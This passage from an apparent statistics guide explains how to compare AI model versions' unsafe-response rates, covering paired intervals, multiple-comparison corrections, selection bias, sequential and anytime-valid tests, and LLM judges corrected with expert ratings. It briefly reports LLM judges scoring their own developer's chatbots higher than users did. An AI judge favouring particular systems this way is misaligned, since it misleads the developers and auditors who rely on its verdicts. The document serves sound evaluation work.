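If the overlapping arms differ in length, the rule compares the overlap with their average length. The rule works for means when each sample has at least 10 observations and neither arm is more than about twice as long as the other. It also works for proportions, even in very small samples, under the same limit on arm lengths. The true p-value is usually a little lower than the one the rule gives.

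No rule based on overlap can work for paired data, because the separate intervals contain no information about the correlation between the paired scores. In *Inference by Eye*, Cumming and Finch (2005) call these intervals "irrelevant" to the difference and advise readers to look for the interval for the difference.

Another option is to draw shorter bars, so that two bars that just touch do mean p = 0.05. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the bars are 83.4% intervals. Cumming objects that most readers will mistake them for 95% intervals and become overconfident. Corotto (2020), in *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality*, extends the method to charts with many groups, where readers want to see the whole pattern. He considers it less important when there are only two groups.

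Comparing two versions with 83.4% intervals would be awkward, because that level is also wrong for paired data. In the invented evaluation, the right level would be about 75% if the prompts were independent, but after allowing for scenarios, the bars would have to be as long as ordinary 92% intervals. A chart of the difference, with one 95% interval and a line at zero, is much easier to read.

### Both mistakes in the invented dataset

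The paired interval for the difference between the old and new versions' unsafe rates runs from −27 to −3 points, which excludes zero. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two rates, 20% to 43% and 8% to 26%, still overlap by about 6 points, so a reader comparing them by eye would probably conclude that the evaluation found no difference. Both kinds of interval treat the prompts as independent.

Cumming's rule also gives the wrong answer here. The intervals overlap by 0.58 of the average arm, which suggests a p-value slightly above 0.05. That would have been about right if the two versions had answered separate sets of 60 prompts, but they answered the same ones. McNemar's mid-p test, which accounts for this pairing, gives a p-value of 0.021.

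An analyst makes the opposite mistake by treating the spreadsheet's 180 rows per version as independent. The intervals shrink to 24–37% and 11–21% and no longer overlap, which makes the evidence that the new version is safer look stronger than it is. The analysis by scenario gives an interval for the difference of −34 to +4 percentage points, which includes zero.

Separate 95% intervals normally do guarantee a significant difference, but only if the assumptions behind them are correct, and these rows are not independent.

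The developer should therefore report the interval for the difference between the two unsafe rates, calculated at the level that matches the claim. If the claim is about other prompts of this kind, the interval should be calculated by scenario. The rates themselves are still worth publishing because they show how common the problem is.

### Standard-error bars

Error bars can show a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, all drawn with the same symbol. With the 60 prompts treated as independent, the invented results would look like this:

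| Bars show | Old version | New version | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation either side | −16% to 76% | −21% to 51% | Large overlap |
| One standard error either side | 24% to 36% | 10% to 20% | Clear gap |
| 83.4% interval | 23% to 39% | 10% to 22% | Almost touching |
| 95% interval | 20% to 43% | 8% to 26% | Some overlap |

The standard deviation describes how much individual verdicts vary, so it is a poor measure of how accurate the average is. An error bar extending one standard error either side of the average is only about a 68% confidence interval.

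Standard-error bars can mislead readers in the opposite direction from 95% intervals, because they can be separate even when the evidence for a difference is weak. If two bars of equal length just touch, the estimates are 2 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is 1.41 times that of each estimate, so the difference is only 1.41 of its own standard errors from zero and the p-value is 0.16. Cumming and Finch's rule for independent samples is that the p-value falls below 0.05 when the gap between the ends of the bars is at least about one standard error.

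Researchers misread both confidence intervals and standard-error bars. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked researchers who had published journal articles to adjust two averages on a chart until the difference was just significant at the 5% level. According to R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012), the 473 respondents' average placement corresponded to p = 0.009 with 95% intervals and p = 0.109 with standard-error bars. Both are close to the p-values for bars that just touch, which suggests that many respondents made the bars just touch, whatever the bars represented. Belia and colleagues also found that many didn't appreciate that it matters whether the data are paired.

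AI developers often don't say clearly what their error bars show. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) looked at recent charts and found that most of those with error bars used standard errors, often without a clear label. Scale AI called the figures on its leaderboard only a "range". Anthropic described its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", but didn't say whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. The evaluation group METR clearly labelled its bars as 95% intervals. Arawjo's examples are not a systematic survey, but they include several of the best-known sources of AI results.

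Arawjo recommends 95% intervals, which would prevent many false claims of a difference. But they would also make real differences look doubtful more often, especially when the models answered the same questions. Developers who claim that one model beats another should also publish the interval for the difference between them.

### What a non-significant difference means

A non-significant result is often compatible with a serious worsening. Suppose the new version's true rate of unsafe responses is 10 percentage points higher than the old version's, and the two versions get different verdicts on 25% of prompts. With 60 independent prompts, the result would be non-significant about two times in three. Showing that two versions are about equally safe requires an equivalence test.

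Developers nevertheless use non-significance to dismiss regressions, meaning categories in which a new model did worse than the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses that were not unsafe in nine categories of difficult conversations. The scores fell in six of them. Subtracting each score from 1 gives these unsafe rates:

| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change from GPT-5.4 (points) |
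|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | +7.5 |
| Hate | 7.3% | 5.7% | 13.2% | +7.5 |
| Self-harm | 3.9% | 1.3% | 4.1% | +2.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 5.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% | +2.5 |
| Other sexual content | 6.0% | 6.7% | 7.5% | +0.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | +0.7 |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 is "on par" with GPT-5.4 and that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant". It doesn't name the exceptions or give sample sizes or intervals. It does trace the hate score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. That explanation is more useful than a significance test because it shows what the model did.

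The extremism result could be weak or strong evidence, depending on the number of conversations. If each conversation got one response, the smallest set that gives a score of 0.925 has 40 conversations and three failures. McNemar's exact test would then give p = 0.25, and Newcombe's interval for the change in failure rate would run from −2.5 to +20 points. The regression would not be significant, but GPT-5.5 could still be unsafe on a fifth of such conversations. With 80 conversations and six failures, the same test would give p = 0.03.

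The self-harm rate roughly tripled. With 200 independent conversations per model, the interval for the change would run from about −0.6 to +6.6 points. With 1,000, it would run from +1.4 to +4.3 points, and the regression would be clear.

An earlier OpenAI statement suggests that some of the regressions were significant. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI described that model's improvements over GPT-5.2 on self-harm and nonviolent illicit behaviour as "statistically significant". The table above shows that GPT-5.5 loses both improvements. For nonviolent illicit behaviour, the rate falls from 0.7% to zero and then rises back to 0.7%, so the same test on the same number of conversations would give the same p-value for the rise as for the fall. Both categories are probably among the unnamed exceptions, unless OpenAI changed the conversations or the test between the cards.

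The GPT-5.5 card also says that "minor regressions are not statistically significant" in tests with images. In one of these tests, the self-harm score fell from 0.999 to 0.987. If the scores are simple shares of responses, a score of 0.999 requires at least 667 responses. In a set of that size, 0.999 would mean one failure and 0.987 would mean nine. A split of nine to one gives an exact p-value of about 0.02, and a larger set would give a smaller one. OpenAI may have corrected for testing several categories, or allowed for related prompts or repeated answers to the same prompt, but the card doesn't describe the test.

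OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again dismisses a regression in the hate category, in tests with images, as not significant. But it gives labelled 95% intervals for jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Similar intervals for the change in each safety category would let readers judge how large a regression OpenAI had ruled out.

### Comparing two versions with the same baseline

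Suppose a developer tests two candidates, X and Y, against the old version on the same 60 prompts. X is the new version from the invented evaluation. To keep the example simple, treat the prompts as independent:

| Comparison | Unsafe verdicts | Discordant prompts | Difference (points) | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against old | 9 against 18 | 3 and 12 | −15 | 0.021 |
| Y against old | 12 against 18 | 5 and 11 | −10 | 0.14 |
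| X against Y | 9 against 12 | 5 and 8 | −5 | 0.42 |

The evaluation doesn't show which candidate is safer, even though X is significantly safer than the old version and Y isn't. X had only three fewer unsafe verdicts than Y, and the interval for the difference between them runs from about −17 to +7 points.

Gelman and Stern (2006) describe this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Their warning also applies to p-values much further apart than 0.049 and 0.051. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example in which identical experiments produce p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, so they differ by 1.53 standard errors. Because both estimates are uncertain, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times that of either estimate. The difference is therefore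 only 1.08 of its own standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.28.

In small studies, one treatment often shows a significant effect while the other doesn't, even when the two are identical. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren't significant differences* gives the example of two equally effective drugs, each tested with 50% power. If the tests are independent, there is a 50% chance that exactly one drug will appear to work. Sharing a baseline makes such split results somewhat less common, but the remedy is still to compare the two drugs, or the two candidate models, directly.

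The same mistake can occur across categories. If a new version's improvement is statistically significant on self-harm but not on psychosis, that doesn't show that it improved more on self-harm. To show that, the evaluators would have to estimate the difference between the two improvements.

### Wording for each kind of interval

These sentences assume a 95% interval for the difference, calculated at the right level, and a 5-point margin fixed in advance:

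| Interval (points) | What the developer can say | What it can't say |
|---|---|---|
| −27 to −3 | "The new version is safer. Its unsafe rate is between 3 and 27 points lower." | "We have halved unsafe responses." |
| −34 to +4 | "The new version is not worse by 5 points or more. We have not shown that it is safer." | "Safety is unchanged." |
| −4 to +3 | "The two unsafe rates differ by less than 5 points." | "The versions are equally safe." |
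| −14 to +8 | "We could not tell whether safety improved or worsened. A worsening of up to 8 points remains possible." | "There was no difference." |
| −1 to +12 | "More responses were unsafe in our test, and the true increase could be as large as 12 points." | "The regression is not significant, so the versions are on a par." |
| +1 to +4 | "The new version is less safe, but by less than the 5 points we had decided to accept." | "The new version is no less safe." |
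| +2 to +12 | "The new version is less safe. We don't know whether the increase exceeds 5 points." | "The increase is within our margin." |
| +6 to +15 | "The new version is less safe by more than the 5 points we had decided to accept." | "There was a slight regression." |

The row with the interval from −34 to +4 describes the invented evaluation. Its developer should add that the result applies to difficult prompts of this kind, as judged by this panel. If both versions answered the same prompts but a report gives only a separate interval for each, readers usually can't tell which of these sentences applies and should ask for the paired results.

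## Comparing many harm categories, many candidate versions and interim results

A 95% interval has its stated reliability only if the evaluators planned one comparison and made it once. In practice, they often compare two versions on a dozen kinds of harm, choose the best of several candidates, or check the results while ratings are still coming in. Each of these practices makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

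### Correcting for many harm categories

Suppose two versions are equally safe, and the evaluators test for a difference in twelve harm categories, with separate prompts for each. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference, so the chance that all twelve do is 0.95¹², or 54%. The chance of at least one false finding is therefore 46%.

The simplest protection is a single primary outcome. The evaluators name one result in the plan, such as the unsafe rate across all categories, and test only that result at the 5% significance level. They can still publish the category results, but as hypotheses to test in the next evaluation.

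A developer that wants to claim improvements in particular categories can use Holm's correction. The evaluators compare the smallest of the twelve p-values with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, even if the categories are related.

A looser approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/12, and so on. It accepts the largest p-value within its limit and all the smaller ones. *Talent or Luck?*, a 2025 study of bias in language models, used this method for its main analysis and Holm's as a stricter check, which kept fewer findings. Holm's is better for a public claim about a particular category, and Benjamini–Hochberg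 is better for deciding which categories to investigate further.

Some safety studies do not correct for multiple comparisons. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three configurations of the Mistral-Large model on six categories of harmful request, and notes that its category tests are uncorrected. In the smallest category, one configuration complied with 5 of 22 requests and another with none. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.049 for this difference, which could not remain significant after Holm's correction for all 18 comparisons.

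The plan also has to specify which tests count towards the correction. *SafeStart* (2026) examines whether language models become less safe when they run with fewer internal components to save computing power. It discloses that the set of tests for Holm's correction was chosen after two models had run. It therefore also reports the results for the 15 tests on the five later models, so readers can see which findings don't depend on that choice.

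### OpenAI's thirteen categories

In its October 2025 addendum, OpenAI compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on thirteen categories, using automated judges. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two versions. The table converts the scores to unsafe rates. A dash means the November addendum has no category with the same name.

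| Category | August version | October version | Change (points) | Change in November addendum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | −65.3 | −69.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | −46.9 | −29.8 |
| Exploitative sexual content | 21.5% | 9.0% | −12.5 | – |
| Self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 28.0% | 20.0% | −8.0 | −10.7 |
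| Self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.4% | 4.1% | −5.3 | −9.9 |
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% | −5.3 | – |
| Nonviolent hate | 20.0% | 14.7% | −5.3 | – |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 21.8% | 16.6% | −5.2 | −7.9 |
| Personal data | 12.4% | 9.2% | −3.2 | −3.4 |
| Threatening hate | 22.0% | 20.9% | −1.1 | – |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +0.8 | −5.6 |

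The unsafe rate fell in twelve of the thirteen categories. If each category had been equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of a split at least that lopsided would have been about 0.003. This calculation assumes the categories are independent, which they aren't, because one change to a model can affect several of them. Even so, the October version very probably did better on these sets overall.

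Claims about single categories are much weaker. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, so this illustration assumes that each version answered 120 separate conversations per category. Without correction, three of the falls would be significant: mental health, emotional reliance and exploitative sexual content. Exploitative sexual content would have the third smallest of the thirteen p-values, about 0.007. That is above Holm's limit of 0.05/11, or 0.0045, so only mental health and emotional reliance would remain significant. It is below the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 3 × 0.05/13, or 0.012, so that method would keep all three.

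The November scores are a reason for caution about the smaller changes, because the rise in extremism became a fall and the improvement on self-harm intent disappeared. Chance may not be the only cause, since the August version's unsafe rate for emotional reliance dropped from 49.3% to 31.2% between the two documents, which suggests that OpenAI had probably changed the conversations or the judges.

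### Claiming that no category got worse

The claim that some category improved needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because a chance result in any one of the twelve categories would be enough to support it. To claim that no category got worse, the developer must show that the new version passes a non-inferiority test in every category. If the new version is truly worse by the margin or more in one category, the developer can make this claim falsely only if that category wrongly passes, which has at most a 2.5% chance of happening. Adding more categories can't raise that chance, so no correction is necessary.

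Requiring all the categories to pass reduces power. If each of twelve independent tests has 80% power, the chance that all twelve pass is 0.8¹², or about 7%. For an 80% chance overall, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly twice as many prompts as 80% power does. With a 5-point margin, 15% of prompts discordant and two equally safe versions, that means about 980 prompts per category and nearly 12,000 in total.

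Even OpenAI's sets might not be large enough. The smallest set that fits both October scores for extremism has 120 conversations, with eight failures by the August version and nine by the October version, so the October version may have done worse by only one response. But if the two versions failed on different conversations, the textbook interval would run from about −6 to +8 points, and the result would not pass with a 5-point margin either.

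A developer with a small budget can require a pass only in the few categories where a worsening would stop the release, and report the others as undecided, with their intervals.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can hide regressions, because the threshold for significance gets stricter as the developer adds categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports worse results than GPT-5.2 Instant in four of eight categories. The largest increase was in graphic violence, from 14.8% unsafe to 21.9%, which OpenAI describes as having "low statistical significance". It is better to retest a category on new prompts whenever its decline passes the uncorrected threshold. Testing twelve categories will often produce false alarms, but a second test will usually expose them.

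### Sharing information between small categories

A category with a dozen prompts gives a very rough estimate. A hierarchical model improves it by assuming that the changes in different categories come from a common distribution, and pulls each category's estimate towards the average:

Estimate = average + *w* × (observed change − average), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + SE²)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true changes across categories, and SE is the standard error of the category's own estimate. A category with little data has a large SE, so *w* is small and the average gets most of the weight. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends such models for benchmarks in which some tasks have far fewer questions than others.

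Pulling estimates towards the average makes them more accurate overall but can hide a category that got worse. Suppose the average change is −15 points and *τ* is 5 points. In a category of 12 prompts, the new version gives one more unsafe response than the old. That is a change of +8.3 points, with a standard error of about 14.4. The weight *w* is 0.11, so the model's estimate is −12.5 points, a large improvement, even though the new version did worse on the prompts in that category. With 400 prompts and the same observed change, the estimate would be +3.7 points.

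The assumption that the categories are alike may be wrong in the cases that matter most. For example, an update that makes a chatbot warmer could reduce cold replies but increase agreement with delusions. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts next to the statistical model's estimates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted its five tasks both separately and with partial pooling, which is a good check on how much pooling changes the answer.

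### Choosing the best of several candidates

Developers often save several checkpoints, or intermediate versions, during training and release the one that scores best. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true unsafe rate of 20%. On 60 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 5.2 points. The lowest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value, so the best-scoring checkpoint will appear to have an unsafe rate of about 12%, even though it is no safer than the others. If the checkpoints answer the same prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the apparent rate will be about 14%.

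Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for this effect in real prompt searches. They tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions with two search methods, then reported the best candidate's score on the same questions used to select it. Across 44 combinations of model and search budget, these scores were too high by an average of 3.1 points for mathematics with random search, and by 1.0 to 1.9 points in the other three settings. Part of the gap arises because their reference score averages over several candidates instead of taking the best one, but their simulations showed that the overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

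The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts, then run both it and the old version on a fresh set. The developer should look at the result of that comparison only once. Zhang and colleagues instead repeatedly split a single set, selecting on one half and scoring on the other. With 60 prompts, each half would have only 30, so writing new prompts is usually better.

Ranking all the candidates takes many more comparisons. In an example from Arawjo, eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. Simple corrections are too strict here because the combinations answer the same items, so their scores are correlated. For evaluations with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which estimates that correlation by resampling the data. Often it is enough to identify a group of candidates that the data can't separate. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay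 and Erickson, 2026) recommends such tiers for comparing models on their worst responses.

### Why significant results from small evaluations exaggerate

Selection also occurs when a developer announces only significant results. Suppose the new version is truly 5 points safer and 25% of prompts are discordant. With 60 independent prompts, the standard error is 6.4 points, so a difference has to exceed about 12.6 points in either direction to be significant. That happens about 12% of the time, and the significant differences average nearly 16 points in size, about three times the true improvement. About one in 40 significant results has the wrong sign.

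If developers announce only significant improvements, a reader can't tell whether a reported 15-point gain is real or a 5-point gain inflated by chance. Publishing every evaluation, including the inconclusive ones, removes this selection. A second evaluation on fresh prompts gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the first having been significant.

### Prompts chosen because the old version failed on them

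Developers often build test sets from past failures, because those are the cases they worry about. Almost any successor will look better on such a set. In the invented evaluation, the old version was unsafe on 18 prompts and the new one was unsafe on only 6 of those, so the unsafe rate appears to fall from 100% to 33%. The same verdicts would make the old version look safer if the developer collected the new version's failures instead. The new version was unsafe on 9 prompts and the old one was unsafe on 6 of those, so the unsafe rate would appear to rise from 67% to 100%.

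This is regression to the mean. Some failures happen by chance and wouldn't recur if the old version answered again. Suppose the old version is unsafe 50% of the time on half of a developer's prompts and 10% of the time on the rest. If the developer runs each prompt once and keeps those on which it failed, it will be unsafe on about 43% of them the next time. An unchanged model would therefore seem to have eliminated more than half of its failures.

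Collecting new responses from the old version removes the bias that comes from luck, but some bias remains because models that are equally safe overall can fail on different prompts. For a fair comparison, the developer should choose prompts without looking at either version's responses, or use prompts that an unrelated model failed on.

This bias probably affects OpenAI's results too, because it developed its test sets from past failures. The two largest falls in its table, for mental health and emotional reliance, came from new sets that it ran on the August version retrospectively. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a 65-point fall, but the size of the fall probably reflects how OpenAI chose the conversations as much as how much safer the model became.

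### Checking the results before the end

Expert ratings arrive slowly, so evaluators are tempted to test interim results and stop once the difference is significant. If the versions are equally safe, testing at the 5% level at five equally spaced points gives about a 14% chance of a false positive. Evaluators who keep collecting data and testing without limit are certain to find a "significant" difference eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

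Medical trials deal with this by using group-sequential limits, which set a stricter threshold for each planned look. Stuart Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's is very strict at first and close to 5% at the end. For five looks at the invented evaluation, the p-value has to be below:

| Prompts rated | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
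| 24 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 36 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 48 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

If the 60 prompts were independent, the final mid-p value of 0.021 would meet the O'Brien–Fleming limit but not Pocock's. The analysis by scenario has a p-value of 0.11, which meets neither. The maximum number of prompts has to rise by about 23% with Pocock's limits, or 3% with O'Brien–Fleming limits, to keep 80% power with five looks.

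Early looks at the results are of little use in such a small evaluation. Even if all of the first 12 prompts favoured the new version, the exact p-value would be 0.0005, far above the first O'Brien–Fleming limit for stopping. One or two looks are usually enough, each after a complete set of scenarios. Stopping because a response encouraged suicide needs no correction for repeated looks, since the developer is then no longer claiming safety.

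### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Group-sequential limits require a schedule of interim checks, but newer methods let evaluators check after every prompt and stop whenever they like. These methods use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true.

To apply this to two versions, the evaluators start with a stake of 1. At each discordant prompt, they multiply it by 1.5 if the new version was the safe one and by 0.5 if the old version was. If the versions are equally safe, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluators can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and claim, at the one-sided 5% level, that the new version is safer.

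In the invented evaluation, 12 wins and 3 losses give a stake of 1.5¹² × 0.5³, or 16.2. Even the best multipliers chosen in hindsight would give only 18. Because the method allows stopping at any time, a result with an exact one-sided p-value of 0.018 can still fall short of the stopping threshold. But if the first eight discordant prompts had all favoured the new version, the stake would have reached 25.6, and the experts could have stopped there.

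Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use the same idea to check whether a model's behaviour has changed. Their test works through a stream of prompts:

1. The baseline model and the current model both respond to a prompt, and a program scores each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
2. A small neural network, trained only on the earlier scores, bets on how the two models' scores will differ.
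3. The stake grows if the bet was right and shrinks if it was wrong.
4. The test reports a change if the stake reaches 20, and otherwise trains the network on the new scores and continues.

A tolerance setting reduces the winnings at each step, so that the test ignores changes below a chosen size. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models and tried to detect the change. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts in nearly 80% of runs. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised a false alarm in 1 of 72 runs, compared with 4 for an ordinary test repeated after every batch. Those counts are too small to show much, and the case for the method depends mainly on the mathematical guarantee.

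The test needs hundreds of prompts and an automated scorer, so most expert panels can't use it. It also tests for any change, so an improvement can trigger an alarm. A run without an alarm doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. The test suits routine monitoring, where an alarm can prompt an expert comparison.

Zhou and colleagues designed their method for audits of 10 to 50 cases, in which the auditor chooses each case after seeing the earlier results. In their experiments, it sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. However, an auditor who looks for difficult cases can't use them to estimate an average unsafe rate. The method instead tests whether the model performs below a set standard on some sizeable group of inputs. To compare two unsafe rates, evaluators still have to fix how they choose the prompts, even if they leave open when to stop.

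## Adding an automated judge to a small set of expert ratings

An automated judge can rate far more prompts than an expert panel can. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected about 60,000 verdicts from five language models for about $157. The same money would buy five expert ratings at the earlier estimate of $29.50 each. A developer with 60 expert-rated prompts could have a judge rate another 600 for almost nothing. The extra ratings can make the comparison more precise, but only if the developer uses the experts' ratings to correct the judge's errors.

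### Why a judge can't simply replace the experts

Like a panel misled by style, a judge that misses more of the new version's failures can make it look safer than it is. Suppose two versions are equally safe, but the judge finds a false improvement of 5 points. With a per-prompt variance of 0.23, adding prompts makes the false result look more certain:

| Prompts rated by the judge | Typical 95% interval (points) | Chance that the interval contains the true difference of zero |
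|---|---|---|
| 60 | −17 to +7 | 87% |
| 600 | −9 to −1 | 28% |
| 6,000 | −6 to −4 | Almost none |

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also warns that, on model leaderboards, adding more comparisons from a biased judge narrows the interval around the estimate without correcting the bias.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which the judge got the direction of the difference between two models wrong. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma 3 appeared 12.7 points less accurate (interval −17.3 to −7.9). The sum of the judge's two accuracy rates minus 1 (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect judge) was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. A second judge, Gemma 4, gave almost the same wrong result (−11.5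 points), so comparing the two judges would not have revealed the error.

Judging safety can be just as difficult. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from tests with adversarial prompts and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. In Gringras's study of scaffolds, replacing the language-model judge with a program that looks for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

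### When the choice of judge matters less

A judge's strictness, like an expert's, cancels out of a comparison if it affects both versions' scores equally.

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, found signs of this when they tested models on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *When No Benchmark Exists*). One language model, the auditor, held a conversation with the model under test, and another judged the transcript. The researchers varied the model in each of the three roles and ran each combination ten times. The tested model explained 52% of the variance that remained after accounting for the auditor and the judge. By the same measure, the auditor explained 28% and the judge 25%. The more capable judges often disagreed by one step on a five-point severity scale, but they rarely disagreed about whether a failure was critical.

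Gautam and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge matters less for the difference between two models than for either model's absolute score. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* adds the condition that the rest of the setup stays fixed. The conclusion is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how much of the judges' disagreement cancels out when two models are compared. They also had no human ratings, so they couldn't check whether the judges were right. Their smallest judge passed, or rated as minor, 44% of the failures that a GPT-5 judge had rated critical or high in severity.

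The finding should not hold when a judge favours one of the models, as several judges did in Han and Kim's study. Their five judges rated 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses on which users had already voted. The correlation between each judge's ranking of the nine chatbots and the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order. In the 23 pairings where users clearly preferred one chatbot, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same winner 22 times. With up to 100 verdicts per pairing, GPT-6 Luna reached a significant result in 14 of the 23 and agreed with the users in only seven of those.

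Claude Opus 5.5 scored chatbots from its developer, Anthropic, 10 points higher than users did on a 100-point scale. Surprisingly, Luna, an OpenAI model, scored them 25 points higher than users did. These figures may not apply to a safety evaluation, because users voted on which response they preferred, not on safety, and Luna ran with its reasoning turned off.

Two versions from one developer are usually more alike than rival companies' chatbots, so more of a judge's bias should cancel out when comparing them. But an update that makes responses longer or warmer could change that bias, and the developer can't detect the change from the judge's ratings alone.

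### Intervals that ignore the choice of judge

An interval based on one judge usually doesn't account for how much the result would change with a different judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, but different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing measured how choices such as which judge to use affect standard errors. Three judges rated 141 responses to 36 prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In this example and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that allowed for such choices.

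Messing also simulated evaluations using matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better response. He checked how often a 95% interval from one judge and one wording of its instructions contained the average over all his judges and wordings. It did so reasonably often with 100 matches but only 78% of the time with 2,000. He recommends averaging over several judges, which kept the rate at 95% or more.

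Messing's wider intervals allow for disagreement among judges, but not for errors the judges share. Han and Kim found that three judges from different companies all disagreed with the user's vote on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of these disagreements probably reflect unusual votes rather than errors by the judges. Messing's model also leaves out any tendency of a judge to favour a particular system, which is the error that matters most when comparing two versions.

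### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of assuming that the judge's errors cancel out, the developer can have experts measure them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. To compare two versions:

1. The developer assembles a pool of prompts and gets a response to each from both versions.
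2. The judge rates all the responses.
3. Experts rate both versions' responses to a random subset of the prompts.
4. The developer takes the judge's average difference on the other prompts and adds the average amount by which the experts' difference departs from the judge's on the subset.

Let *E* be a prompt's score of −1, 0 or +1 from the experts' verdicts, and *A* its score from the automated judge's. If experts rate *n* prompts and only the judge rates another *N*, then:

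Estimate = mean of *A* on the *N* prompts + mean of (*E* − *A*) on the *n* prompts

Variance = Var(*A*)/*N* + Var(*E* − *A*)/*n*

If the judge makes the new version look 5 points too safe, it does so on average in both sets, so the second term of the estimate removes the error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corresponding estimate of a single model's rate is unbiased at any sample size. The correction aligns the judge with the experts, so any mistakes in the experts' verdicts remain.

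A poor judge makes the correction itself very uncertain, because *E* − *A* varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, *w*:

Estimate = mean of *E* on the *n* prompts + *w* × (mean of *A* on the *N* prompts − mean of *A* on the *n* prompts)

Variance = *w*² × Var(*A*)/*N* + Var(*E* − *wA*)/*n*

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The variance is smallest when *w* = Cov(*E*, *A*)/[(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*A*)], and the developer estimates this value from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the judge is biased.

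### A worked example

Suppose experts rate 60 prompts, the judge rates those and 600 more, and both sets of scores have a per-prompt variance of 0.23. The benefit depends on the correlation between the experts' and the judge's scores:

| Method | Correlation | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of expert-rated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | – | 6.2 | 60 |
| Simple correction | 0.7 | 5.2 | 86 |
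| Tuned correction | 0.7 | 4.6 | 108 |
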